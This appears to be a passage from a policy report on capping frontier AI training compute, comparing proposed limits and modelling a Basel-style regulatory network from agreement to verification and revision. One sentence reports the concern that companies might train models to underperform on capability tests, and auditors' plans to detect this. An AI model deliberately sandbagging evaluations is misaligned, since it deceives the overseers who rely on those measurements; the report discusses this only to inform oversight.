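| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹² | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: 2 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning: training on 1 trillion of them | 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 0.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 12.2 × 10²⁴ |

Chip records can confirm the figure for the main run. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40% of that peak for 1.8 million seconds (21 days), they perform 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total for all stages is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. If the developer left out the compute used to generate synthetic data it discarded, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

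### Two ways to lower the count

The developer in the example could publish the synthetic data. The 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate it would then no longer count, leaving a total of 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public data because a developer often cannot tell whether a text on the internet came from an AI model. Competitors could also train on the published data, but a developer close to a legal limit might accept that.

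Distillation reduces the counted compute more, because training on a strong model's output can make up for much of the training that a smaller model skips. Suppose training the 500-billion-parameter model took 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Generating only 1 trillion tokens with it takes 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model on these and 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text takes another 3.6 × 10²⁴. The count is 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the threshold, although nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP contributed to the result.

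A limit on every training run would also apply to the parent model, so a developer could not escape it entirely through distillation. Developers could still use distillation to get around the limit if the parent model was trained before the limit began or came from a company in a country without one. Banks similarly learned to lower their risk-weighted assets under the Basel rules without lowering their risks.

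The guidelines leave another gap when one company modifies another's model. The second company takes on a developer's duties only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, the modified model has used 1.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but neither company has crossed a threshold. The Commission admits that few modifications today exceed the one-third threshold and says it may revise the rule.

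Even the 30% tolerance would be generous in a limit. A 30% increase takes two months when compute grows fivefold a year, but it would take nearly seven months under a limit that rose by 58% a year.

### The 0.2 OOMs/year target

The most specific proposal for a limit that rises each year is a 2023 forum post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. It proposes that humanity keep growth in training compute below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) per year from 2020 to 2050, a figure it takes from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. The post models its target on the 2°C climate target, which governments and campaigners could all support while disagreeing about policy. It leaves open how to enforce the limit so that people who disagree about policy can support it too.

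The limit for a given year is:

largest permitted run = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP

The limit grows by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, so it doubles every 18 months and rises a hundredfold in a decade. Actual compute growth is faster. The post cites a factor of about 3.2 a year, and Epoch AI's current estimate is 5.

| At the start of | Limit (FLOP) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
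| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Roughly the largest run at the time, according to the post |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | A sixth of Llama 3.1 405B |
| 2027 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | The EU's threshold |
| 2032 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | California's and New York's threshold |
| 2035 | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | Slightly less than Grok 4 |
| 2036 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | Slightly more than Grok 4 |

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would be allowed only from about the middle of 2035. xAI released the model ten years earlier, in July 2025, when the limit would have been a hundred times lower, at 5 × 10²⁴. By the post's calculation, GPT-4 should have come no earlier than March 2029, so the target would have been a moratorium on larger models until then. Little would have been lost, according to the post, because the economy needs five to ten years to absorb a technology such as ChatGPT, but the post gives no evidence for this estimate.

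The formula starts from a fixed past date, 1 January 2022, so that countries wanting a looser limit can't get one by stalling. If the limit started from the largest run on the day of an agreement, a year's delay at fivefold growth would make the starting point five times as high, equivalent to three and a half years of growth at 58%. Companies can still train larger models while the talks continue.

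### Objections and replies

Commenters on the post worried that unused hardware would pile up. If chips improve faster than the limit rises, the gap between what companies may train and what they could train widens every year. Anyone who broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could then make a sudden leap. One commenter therefore wanted the limit to grow slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another pointed out that the limit already does, since it doubles every 18 months, and the first commenter agreed.

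That concession was premature, because higher spending has driven most of the growth in training compute. If the compute available for one run kept growing fivefold a year while the limit grew by 58%, the gap would widen by a factor of about 31 in three years. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, but they would still want many to serve customers, and could switch those to training. A third commenter accepted that there would be a gap, but argued that stopping cheats from exploiting it might be easier than making advanced AI safe in a hurry.

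The base date drew a more practical objection. Two weeks before the post, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which used far more compute than the formula allowed. A commenter predicted that companies and countries without such a model would refuse a limit that made them second-class until 2029, and wanted the ceiling set at the current level. One reply was that nuclear non-proliferation had succeeded even though the treaty let some countries keep their weapons. The commenter answered that those countries could threaten the others, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The post's defender then appealed to the distinction between a target and a policy.

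The objection is much stronger now, because the largest known run is a hundred times over the line, while GPT-4 was about 18 times over it on the post's figures. The argument against rewarding delay remains sound, but it doesn't depend on using 2022. Any date has the same effect if negotiators fix it before they start and refuse to move it.

A commenter suggested limiting the yearly improvement in a basket of test scores, because this would also catch progress that needs no extra compute. A reply proposed that regulators limit compute directly and use the basket to adjust the limit, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. The weakness, which the commenter later noticed, is that developers would turn to abilities the basket doesn't measure.

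### How better methods break a fixed factor

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. To allow for it, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year. The growth rates multiply:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × yearly gain from better methods

If regulators want effective compute to grow no more than fourfold a year, they have to limit the growth in training compute to 4 divided by the annual gain from better methods. Training compute can grow by a factor of 1.33 if that gain is threefold, but if it is sixfold the factor is 0.67, and the largest permitted run has to shrink by a third every year.

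| Yearly gain from methods | Permitted growth factor | Limit after three years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2.22 | 1,097 |
| 2.8 | 1.43 | 292 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 237 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 5.3 | 0.75 | 43 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 30 |

Published estimates cover most of that range. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times (halving every 14 to 5 months). Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. Ho's data end before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, so the current rate could well be higher.

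Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gain came from a few changes that help large models much more than small ones. Regulators who took the rate from small experiments would therefore underestimate the gain at the frontier, where the limit applies.

If a network expected a threefold gain and fixed the growth factor at 1.33, but the true gain was sixfold, effective compute would grow eightfold a year instead of fourfold. After three years, it would be eight times the intended level. The network probably could not detect the error until later, because researchers estimate the gain from models that developers have already trained. Bank supervisors had a similar problem with default rates, but those became visible in a recession.

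The 2023 post tries to deal with this by measuring a model's "effective training footprint". If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it rises by the same factor. If this adjustment covered all algorithmic progress since 2022, at a factor of 2.8 a year, it would reduce the 2026 limit from 6.3 × 10²⁴ actual FLOP to about 10²³, the level at which the EU begins to regard a model as general-purpose. But the post counts only major innovations, and somebody would have to decide which those are, so its year-by-year limits are a less reliable guide than they seem to what a developer could train.

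### A fixed ceiling

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, wants a ceiling that does not rise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Companies could keep using existing models. The ceiling happens to equal the starting point of the 0.2 OOMs/year target, and Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times as much compute.

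A fixed ceiling avoids the question of how fast the limit should grow, but better algorithms would still let developers train more capable models under it. If algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years achieve what now takes 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Under their proposal, an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, could change the thresholds. They want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties so that the agreement stays flexible.

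Inspectors would find the research ban much harder to verify than the ceiling. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, which governments can track. A new algorithm may need only a few researchers and some small experiments, so the proposal relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would also give up useful AI, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not exist. These drawbacks may be acceptable to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, as they say many experts do, but a government that thinks the risk is remote has little reason to accept them.

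### Regulating how companies divide their compute

A limit on the largest training run leaves a company free to use the rest of its chips for experiments, which is how it finds better methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*, would restrict those experiments too. Its main proposal would require a company to devote minimum shares of its total compute to two uses, for example at least 70% to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI systems that help with the research.

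The publication rule helps because an auditor often can't tell safety research from work that improves capabilities. If a company has to publish the results and most of the code, it pays the full cost of any improvement in capabilities but shares the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of about 5%, allow some redactions and raise the share once the rules worked.

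A company could also exploit the customers' share. An outside firm could use the company's model to produce training data and sell the data back, or the company could train on its records of customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check how the company used its chips.

The government would measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including those they use only internally, and raise the minimum shares if progress was too fast. It could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Companies might train their models to underperform on such tests, but the AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the test tasks and looking for hidden ability.

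A fixed share does not limit the total amount of compute, however. A company that runs 800,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, carries out about 10²⁸ operations a year. Its remaining 5% is 5 × 10²⁶, which is enough for a training run the size of Grok 4 but would leave nothing for experiments. If the company triples its chips, the allowance also triples unless the government changes the shares. A compute growth factor would prevent the larger run but not the experiments, so the two rules complement each other.

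In the long run, the AI Futures Project prefers a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, such as a chance of about 1% a month of causing an existential catastrophe. It calls that level enormously high but perhaps hard to achieve. It objects to constant shares mainly because they slow development most while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less. But it concedes that companies could put pressure on assessors, and that a government could abuse the assessments to punish a particular company. A compute rule applies the same number to everyone, and breaches are easier to prove.

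That advantage is greater for a limit on single runs than for minimum shares, because an inspector can check a run from the records of one project but has to know what all of a company's chips are doing to check shares. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors could do this within the United States, but expects that an agreement with China would need more intrusive access and probably new monitoring hardware in data centres.

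## A shared compute growth factor worked through, from agreement to revision

Suppose national AI regulators form a network like the Basel Committee, with no treaty and no legal power over any developer. They agree that no training run may exceed 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 and that the limit will double every year, to 2 × 10²⁷ in 2028 and 4 × 10²⁷ in 2029. No government has proposed these figures, which serve only to illustrate each step from the choice of members to the first revision.

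### Choosing members

The Basel Committee started with about a dozen countries that had large international banks, and it admitted China, India and Brazil only in 2009. AI compute is concentrated in far fewer places. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters, and China had 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the EU's share at 5%.

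Other countries matter because they make the chips. The last column of the table draws on the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, and on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI agreements.

| Jurisdiction | Share of AI compute on its territory | Part in making AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI compute; Micron makes memory |
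| China | About 15% | Huawei has a small but growing share |
| EU | About 5% | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits |
| Taiwan | Part of the remaining 5% | TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip |
| South Korea | Part of the remaining 5% | SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three makers of the fast memory these chips need |

The national shares are rough estimates. Abecassis and colleagues count about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 in October 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the estimates by country are based on less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China only 11%, measured by electrical power and based on who owns the chips. By any of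 these figures, the governments of the United States and China have authority over most of the world's AI compute.

The founding members would therefore have to include the United States and China, and should include the EU, South Korea and Taiwan because of their control over chip production. Taiwan's membership would be awkward, and Beijing would have to agree to it, but Taiwan could join as a jurisdiction rather than a state. The Basel Committee admits members on that basis, and Hong Kong has had a seat alongside China's since 2009. Taiwan also already takes part in APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, as "Chinese Taipei". The Gulf states should join early too, because they are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If they were left out, developers would have a reason to train there to escape the limits, much as BCCI used Luxembourg and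 the Cayman Islands to escape full supervision.

Fewer governments have to strike the main bargain than in banking, which weakens the objection that a network with both the United States and China could never reach consensus and one without them would be pointless. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would hold for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before a company somewhere else caught up. If they are right, the two countries could start a network alone but would soon need other countries to join.

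### Defining the quantity

The Committee spent most of its five years on Basel II deciding how to measure risk-weighted assets. Regulators of AI would have an easier start, because the EU's guidelines already set out which operations count as training compute. To support a limit, those guidelines would need changes, including one to deal with training that continues over several years. Suppose a developer uses each year's full limit to train the same model in 2027, 2028 and 2029. If each year's training counts as a separate run, the model has had (1 + 2 + 4) × 10²⁷ = 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2029, 75% more than that year's limit. So the network should count all the compute that has gone into a model since its first run, including the training of any older model used to train it.

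A limit on training compute will permit some dangerous models and forbid some harmless ones. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the proposals made since 2023 and report a common criticism that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a law of nature. The alternatives they list are the number of parameters, the amount and quality of data, and estimated capabilities. Parameters are harder to monitor, data quality has no standard measure, and capabilities are hard to predict before training. That leaves compute as the only practical candidate, because a limit has to apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

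Mehta warns that fixed thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. This is a problem when crossing the threshold triggers safety tests, but it matters less when the threshold is a limit, because regulators want companies to stay below it.

### Agreeing the first limit and factor

In 1988 the Committee set its minimum capital ratio at 8% when the average in member countries was already 9.3%, so most banks had little to change. A first compute limit would also be easier to accept if it were close to what developers already do, but nobody outside the companies knows what that is. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, it will reach about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in January 2027, and the limit in this example will not catch up until 2030. If the forum estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026 is right, the limit will catch up in 2028. The leading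 company could therefore wait one year or three under the same text, so developers would have to show regulators their records before negotiators could settle on a number. The Committee's impact studies, in which banks calculated what a draft would cost them, are a good model for collecting this information.

A factor of 2 slows development without stopping it. If better methods multiply the value of each operation by 3 a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6 a year under the limit, compared with 5 × 3 = 15 at the recent pace. Effective compute would double about every four and a half months instead of every three.

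Negotiators would struggle more with the starting level. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for an outright ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A limit that doubles every year would take ten years to rise from the lowest to the highest. Anyone who thinks 10²⁴ is the highest safe level will regard this example as reckless, and no current evidence would settle the disagreement.

The Committee could not have proved that 8% was the right number either. The number was still useful, because each supervisor could tell its banks that their foreign competitors faced the same minimum. A common compute limit could ease competition between countries in the same way, even if they picked it by haggling. But agreement among regulators is no evidence that the limit is low enough to be safe.

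### Adoption in national law

American bank supervisors could adopt the 1988 standard under powers they already had, while the European Community had to legislate. The three largest jurisdictions would probably all need new laws to adopt a compute limit.

| | Nearest existing power | What a limit would need |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold and order changes to models on the market | An act of the Parliament and the Council that forbids larger runs; the Commission could then set the yearly number by delegated act |
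| United States | The Commerce Department controls exports of chips | An act of Congress that lets an agency limit training inside the country |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration can order companies to change services offered to the public | A law, or a regulation from the State Council (the cabinet), that covers training itself |

In Europe the ban itself would have to be in the legislation, because a delegated act cannot change a law's essential elements. In the United States Congress would have to give the agency a clear mandate, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required one before an agency decides a question of great economic importance. China could probably act fastest, and a draft of a Chinese AI law already used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

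Each law should contain the formula, 10²⁷ × 2^(year − 2027), and not just the 2027 limit, so that the limit rises each year without another vote. The law should also let the regulator adopt a different growth factor once the network has agreed on one.

Suppose one member promises in 2027 to adopt the limit, but its legislature takes two years longer than the others to pass it. The member's largest training run in 2027 uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and its developers keep increasing the compute in their largest runs fivefold each year.

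| Year | Limit (FLOP) | Late adopter's largest run (FLOP) | Times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 |
| 2029 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.25 |

Developers in the other countries are not allowed to train a model of that size until 2032, so the late member has gained a three-year lead by adopting the limit two years late. Basel's transition periods let banks build up capital gradually, but a developer can't gradually undo a training run. If the network bars the late member's developers from training anything larger until the limit reaches the size of their existing model, its legislature has a reason to delay again.

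The members could make the limit start everywhere on the day the last of the largest jurisdictions adopts it. That would remove the penalty for adopting early, but it would let the slowest legislature hold up everyone, as the missing American rule held up the trading-book rules in Europe and Britain. A fixed base year, as in the 0.2 OOMs/year target, is better. A latecomer would keep the models it had already trained but would not get a higher limit. The other members could keep the oversized models out of their markets until the limit rose enough to allow them, but the latecomer's companies could still use them for their own research.

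#### Whether the home or the host country applies the limit

Bank supervisors divided the work between the country where a bank has its head office and the country where it does business. A training run can involve more parties. For example, an American developer may rent chips that another company owns in a data centre in the Gulf. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who owns or uses it.

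If only the host country applied the limit, a developer could split a training job between two countries, using 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in each. Each host would see a run well below 10²⁷, although the total is 1.2 × 10²⁷. If only the home country applied it, a company could move its head office to avoid it. Both countries therefore have to apply it. The home regulator would add up the developer's training worldwide, as bank supervisors learned to do, and the host would check the chips on its own territory.

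| | Data centre in a member country | Data centre outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Developer from a member country | Home country counts the total, host checks the site | Home country applies the limit without an inspector on site |
| Developer from outside | Host country applies the limit | Nobody applies it |

Reciprocity would cover the first column and half of the second. It might even be simpler than in banking, because there is only one number to apply. Reciprocity lets countries set different rates for the countercyclical buffer because a British borrower is in Britain whichever bank lends the money, so a foreign bank cannot escape the British rate by lending from Paris. It could not support different national growth factors in the same way, because developers can move a training run to another country. If Britain chose a lower factor than its neighbours, developers would train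 in those countries instead, and other members' promises to apply the British factor inside Britain would not stop them.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so if the United States regulated chip owners under home-country law, its rules would cover many data centres abroad. Host governments may resent having American law applied on their soil. Bank supervisors met the same resentment, and usually responded by asking the host's permission to inspect and by restricting banks from countries that refused. Neither remedy would help in the case in the last cell of the table, where the only control left is over the supply of chips.

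### Checking

The Basel peer reviews compare a member's written rules with the standard. The same method would apply to compute limits, but rivals who suspect each other of hiding a training run would also want to check data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims and confirming that there are no undeclared uses.

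An undeclared run of 10²⁷ FLOP that lasts 100 days would need about 290,000 H100s, if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 such chips, the site would draw about 290 megawatts. Satellite images reveal undisguised data centres above 10 megawatts fairly reliably, because the cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. In the one test Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

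Deliberate concealment is harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. How much this matters depends on the limit, so the table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach two limits, assuming the same speed per chip.

| Chips at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
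| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Scher and colleagues want a ceiling of 10²⁴, but sites that nobody could reliably find could reach that level. With a ceiling of 10²⁷, only the largest hidden sites would matter. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unexplained after further work. A million chips in one place could reach 10²⁷ in a month. It is very unlikely that anyone has hidden a gigawatt data centre, but several governments could each have hidden a smaller one.

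At known sites, inspectors could begin by counting chips. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so a site with 50,000 of them can do no more than about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An inspector could clear the site for that period from the count alone, provided it was not sharing a job with another site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting this way, by excluding as much as possible of the compute that could not support a large run. Cloud companies also record which chips a customer used and for how long, because they bill for them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The regulator could compare those records with the developer's own figures.

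Larger sites need closer attention, for example to confirm that a data centre declared for serving customers is not training a model. Two recent experiments are encouraging. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the power supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter at a data centre's input cable. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of the eight ways they then tried to hide a run, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method. The strongest form of this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs.

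In small-scale tests, a developer that hid a run by training in this irregular way also needed 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. If that held at full scale, a hidden run of 6.25 times the limit would only match an ordinary run of 1.7 to 3.2 times the limit.

The other experiment used real hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training. A model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the recording periods that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains while the inspector is recording examples of supposedly permitted work, the model can later miss hidden training.

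Neither result comes from a working data centre with thousands of chips. The meter detects a rhythm, so other periodic work can also set it off. And both methods show only whether a site is training, while enforcing a limit on size requires knowing how much. They would be most useful at sites where the operator has declared no training.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine more ambitious tools: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and physical sensors. For now, they expect determined states to be able to get round all of these. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are already available, though nobody knows how effective they would be. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts' estimates for verification built into chips range from two years and tens of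 millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

Governments will object that inspectors could steal secrets. The cruder checks ease this concern, because counting chips and metering a cable reveal nothing about a model's code. However, even a data centre's location may be militarily sensitive.

Outsiders have the least hope of checking improvements in methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents, and no one could find every cluster of that size. A network could therefore check training compute reasonably well but could hardly check effective compute at all.

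### When a member breaks ranks

When the Committee gave the EU a poor grade, the EU kept its seat and its exceptions. Banking could tolerate this because others had their own reasons to penalise a weak bank. Creditors might charge it more to borrow, and a host country could refuse it a branch. A developer that exceeds a compute limit may instead be rewarded, because it gets a better model that customers will pay for and investors will value.

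A country that broke the limit could benefit quickly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Assume that this gap reflects effective compute alone, that methods improve threefold a year everywhere, and that the leading country keeps to the limit while the trailing country does not. The leading country's effective compute then grows sixfold a year and the trailing country's fifteenfold, so the trailing country catches up in about 21 months. Detection and response would both have to happen within that time.

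Belfield proposes that only countries with a certified system of AI regulation should be allowed to import advanced chips. He points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. If a country that had been keeping up with that growth lost access to new chips, after one year it would have 30% of the compute it could otherwise have expected, and after two years 9%.

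This would deter most countries but would work badly against the two that matter most, China and the United States. China already lives under American export controls and makes some of its own chips, so there is less to withhold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American site. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cut off the United States, which is their biggest customer and which all three depend on for their defence. Chips might work better as an inducement. The United States could relax its controls on exports to China in return for inspections of how the chips are used. Baker and colleagues suggest such inspections could replace blanket bans. American politicians would have to accept that China would get more compute for everything the limit does not cover.

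The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government before a large training run, and the cloud company confirms the notification before it provides the chips. This would stop a developer that rents chips, but it would do little to stop Google or Meta, which own their chips and train their own models. It would do nothing to stop a government that had decided to break the limit and told its cloud companies to help.

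**Market access.** The EU could fine a company or keep its model off the market. At the AI Act's maximum of 3% of turnover, a company with revenue of $50 billion would pay $1.5 billion. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion, so a company might treat the fine as part of the price of a better model. Exclusion from the market would hurt more. But a company that used the model only for its own research would lose no sales, and an oversized model may be worth most in research.

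These measures could probably make cheating not worthwhile for most countries, and for companies whose own governments want to stop them. They would not do so for the United States, and would do so only partly for China. If either government backed a breach, the other's main response would be to abandon the limit too. That threat may still deter a breach if both prefer the limit to an unrestricted race.

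A government's incentive to cheat depends on what it believes about advanced AI. Scher and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence would probably end in disaster for whoever won it. A government that shared this view would see nothing to gain by cheating, and verification would mainly have to reassure it that others were complying. But cheating would seem to offer a large gain to a government that saw advanced AI as an ordinary source of wealth and military power. Bank supervisors never had to settle this kind of question, because nobody doubted that a bank failure was bad for the country that had to pay for it.

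### Revising the factor

If methods improve sixfold a year, rather than threefold as the network assumed, effective compute grows twelvefold a year instead of sixfold. After three years it is 1,728 times its starting level instead of 216, or 8 times the plan. Better methods alone would have produced all the planned growth, so the limit should never have risen. To return to the plan in the fourth year, the network would have to cut the limit from 8 × 10²⁷ back to 10²⁷.

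The next table shows how long a correction would take if it followed the Committee's timetables. Each timetable runs from first proposal to EU law, except in the first row, which stops at the agreed text. The third column shows how much the largest run outside any limit would grow during the delay if it grows fivefold a year. The last column shows how far effective compute inside the network would rise above the plan in that time, at the rate in this example.

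| Basel timetable | Years | Growth of the largest run outside the limit | Further excess inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III (2010), agreement only | 1.0 | 5 times | 2 times |
| Basel I | 2.0 | 25 times | 4 times |
| Basel III (2010) | 3.5 | 280 times | 11 times |
| Basel II | 7.0 | 78,000 times | 128 times |
| Basel III, 2017 package | 9.5 | 4 million times | 720 times |

Nobody could build enough chips to reach the largest of these figures, so growth would slow well before then. Still, the figures show that a network that revised its factor as slowly as Basel II was developed would correct a mistake long after it mattered. Regulators have sometimes acted much faster. In March 2020 the Committee's overseers postponed the 2017 package within about two weeks, and the Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer overnight. Each changed one date or number under existing rules.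 If national laws let regulators adopt a new factor without a legislative vote, a revision could be nearly as fast, provided that the members agreed, so the most important choice is how they reach agreement.

Members could renegotiate the growth factor by consensus, which is how the Basel Committee revises its standards. Consensus protects each member from being outvoted, which makes joining easier, but it also lets any member that gains from the current factor block a change. The developers with the best methods would benefit most from a factor that was too generous, and they would lobby their government before every meeting.

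Under a formula with national discretion, each regulator could recalculate the factor from the latest estimate of the gain from better methods, and depart from the result if it explained why, as with the countercyclical buffer. But estimates of that gain are too uncertain for this to maintain a common limit. If effective compute is to grow sixfold a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range gives a factor of 6 / 1.8 = 3.3, and the high end gives 6 / 5.3 = 1.1. After three years, a country that used the low end would have a limit 25 times as high as one that used the high end, and both regulators could cite the same paper to defend their choice.

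The default holds unless members agree otherwise, so the outcome depends on what the default is. The table compares two defaults by showing effective compute after three years as a multiple of its starting level. The planned multiple was 216.

| Default | Methods improve 3 times a year | Methods improve 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The limit doubles every year | 216, as planned | 1,728, or 8 times the plan |
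| The limit stays where it is | 27, an eighth of the plan | 216, as planned |

The default determines who has to persuade the others. If it is doubling, the people who are worried must do so, and if it is a freeze, those who want larger models must. Renegotiation by consensus also has a default, which is whatever the text provides for when the talks fail, and negotiators who leave this unclear will have chosen one unintentionally.

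Finke's paper is the most careful treatment of when such a limit should be relaxed. It describes a compute limit that rises in steps as the parties meet certain conditions, and grades seven options on criteria that include accuracy and sovereignty. Accuracy means that the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, and sovereignty means that states keep some freedom to leave or decide for themselves.

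| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
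| Conditions that a new body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

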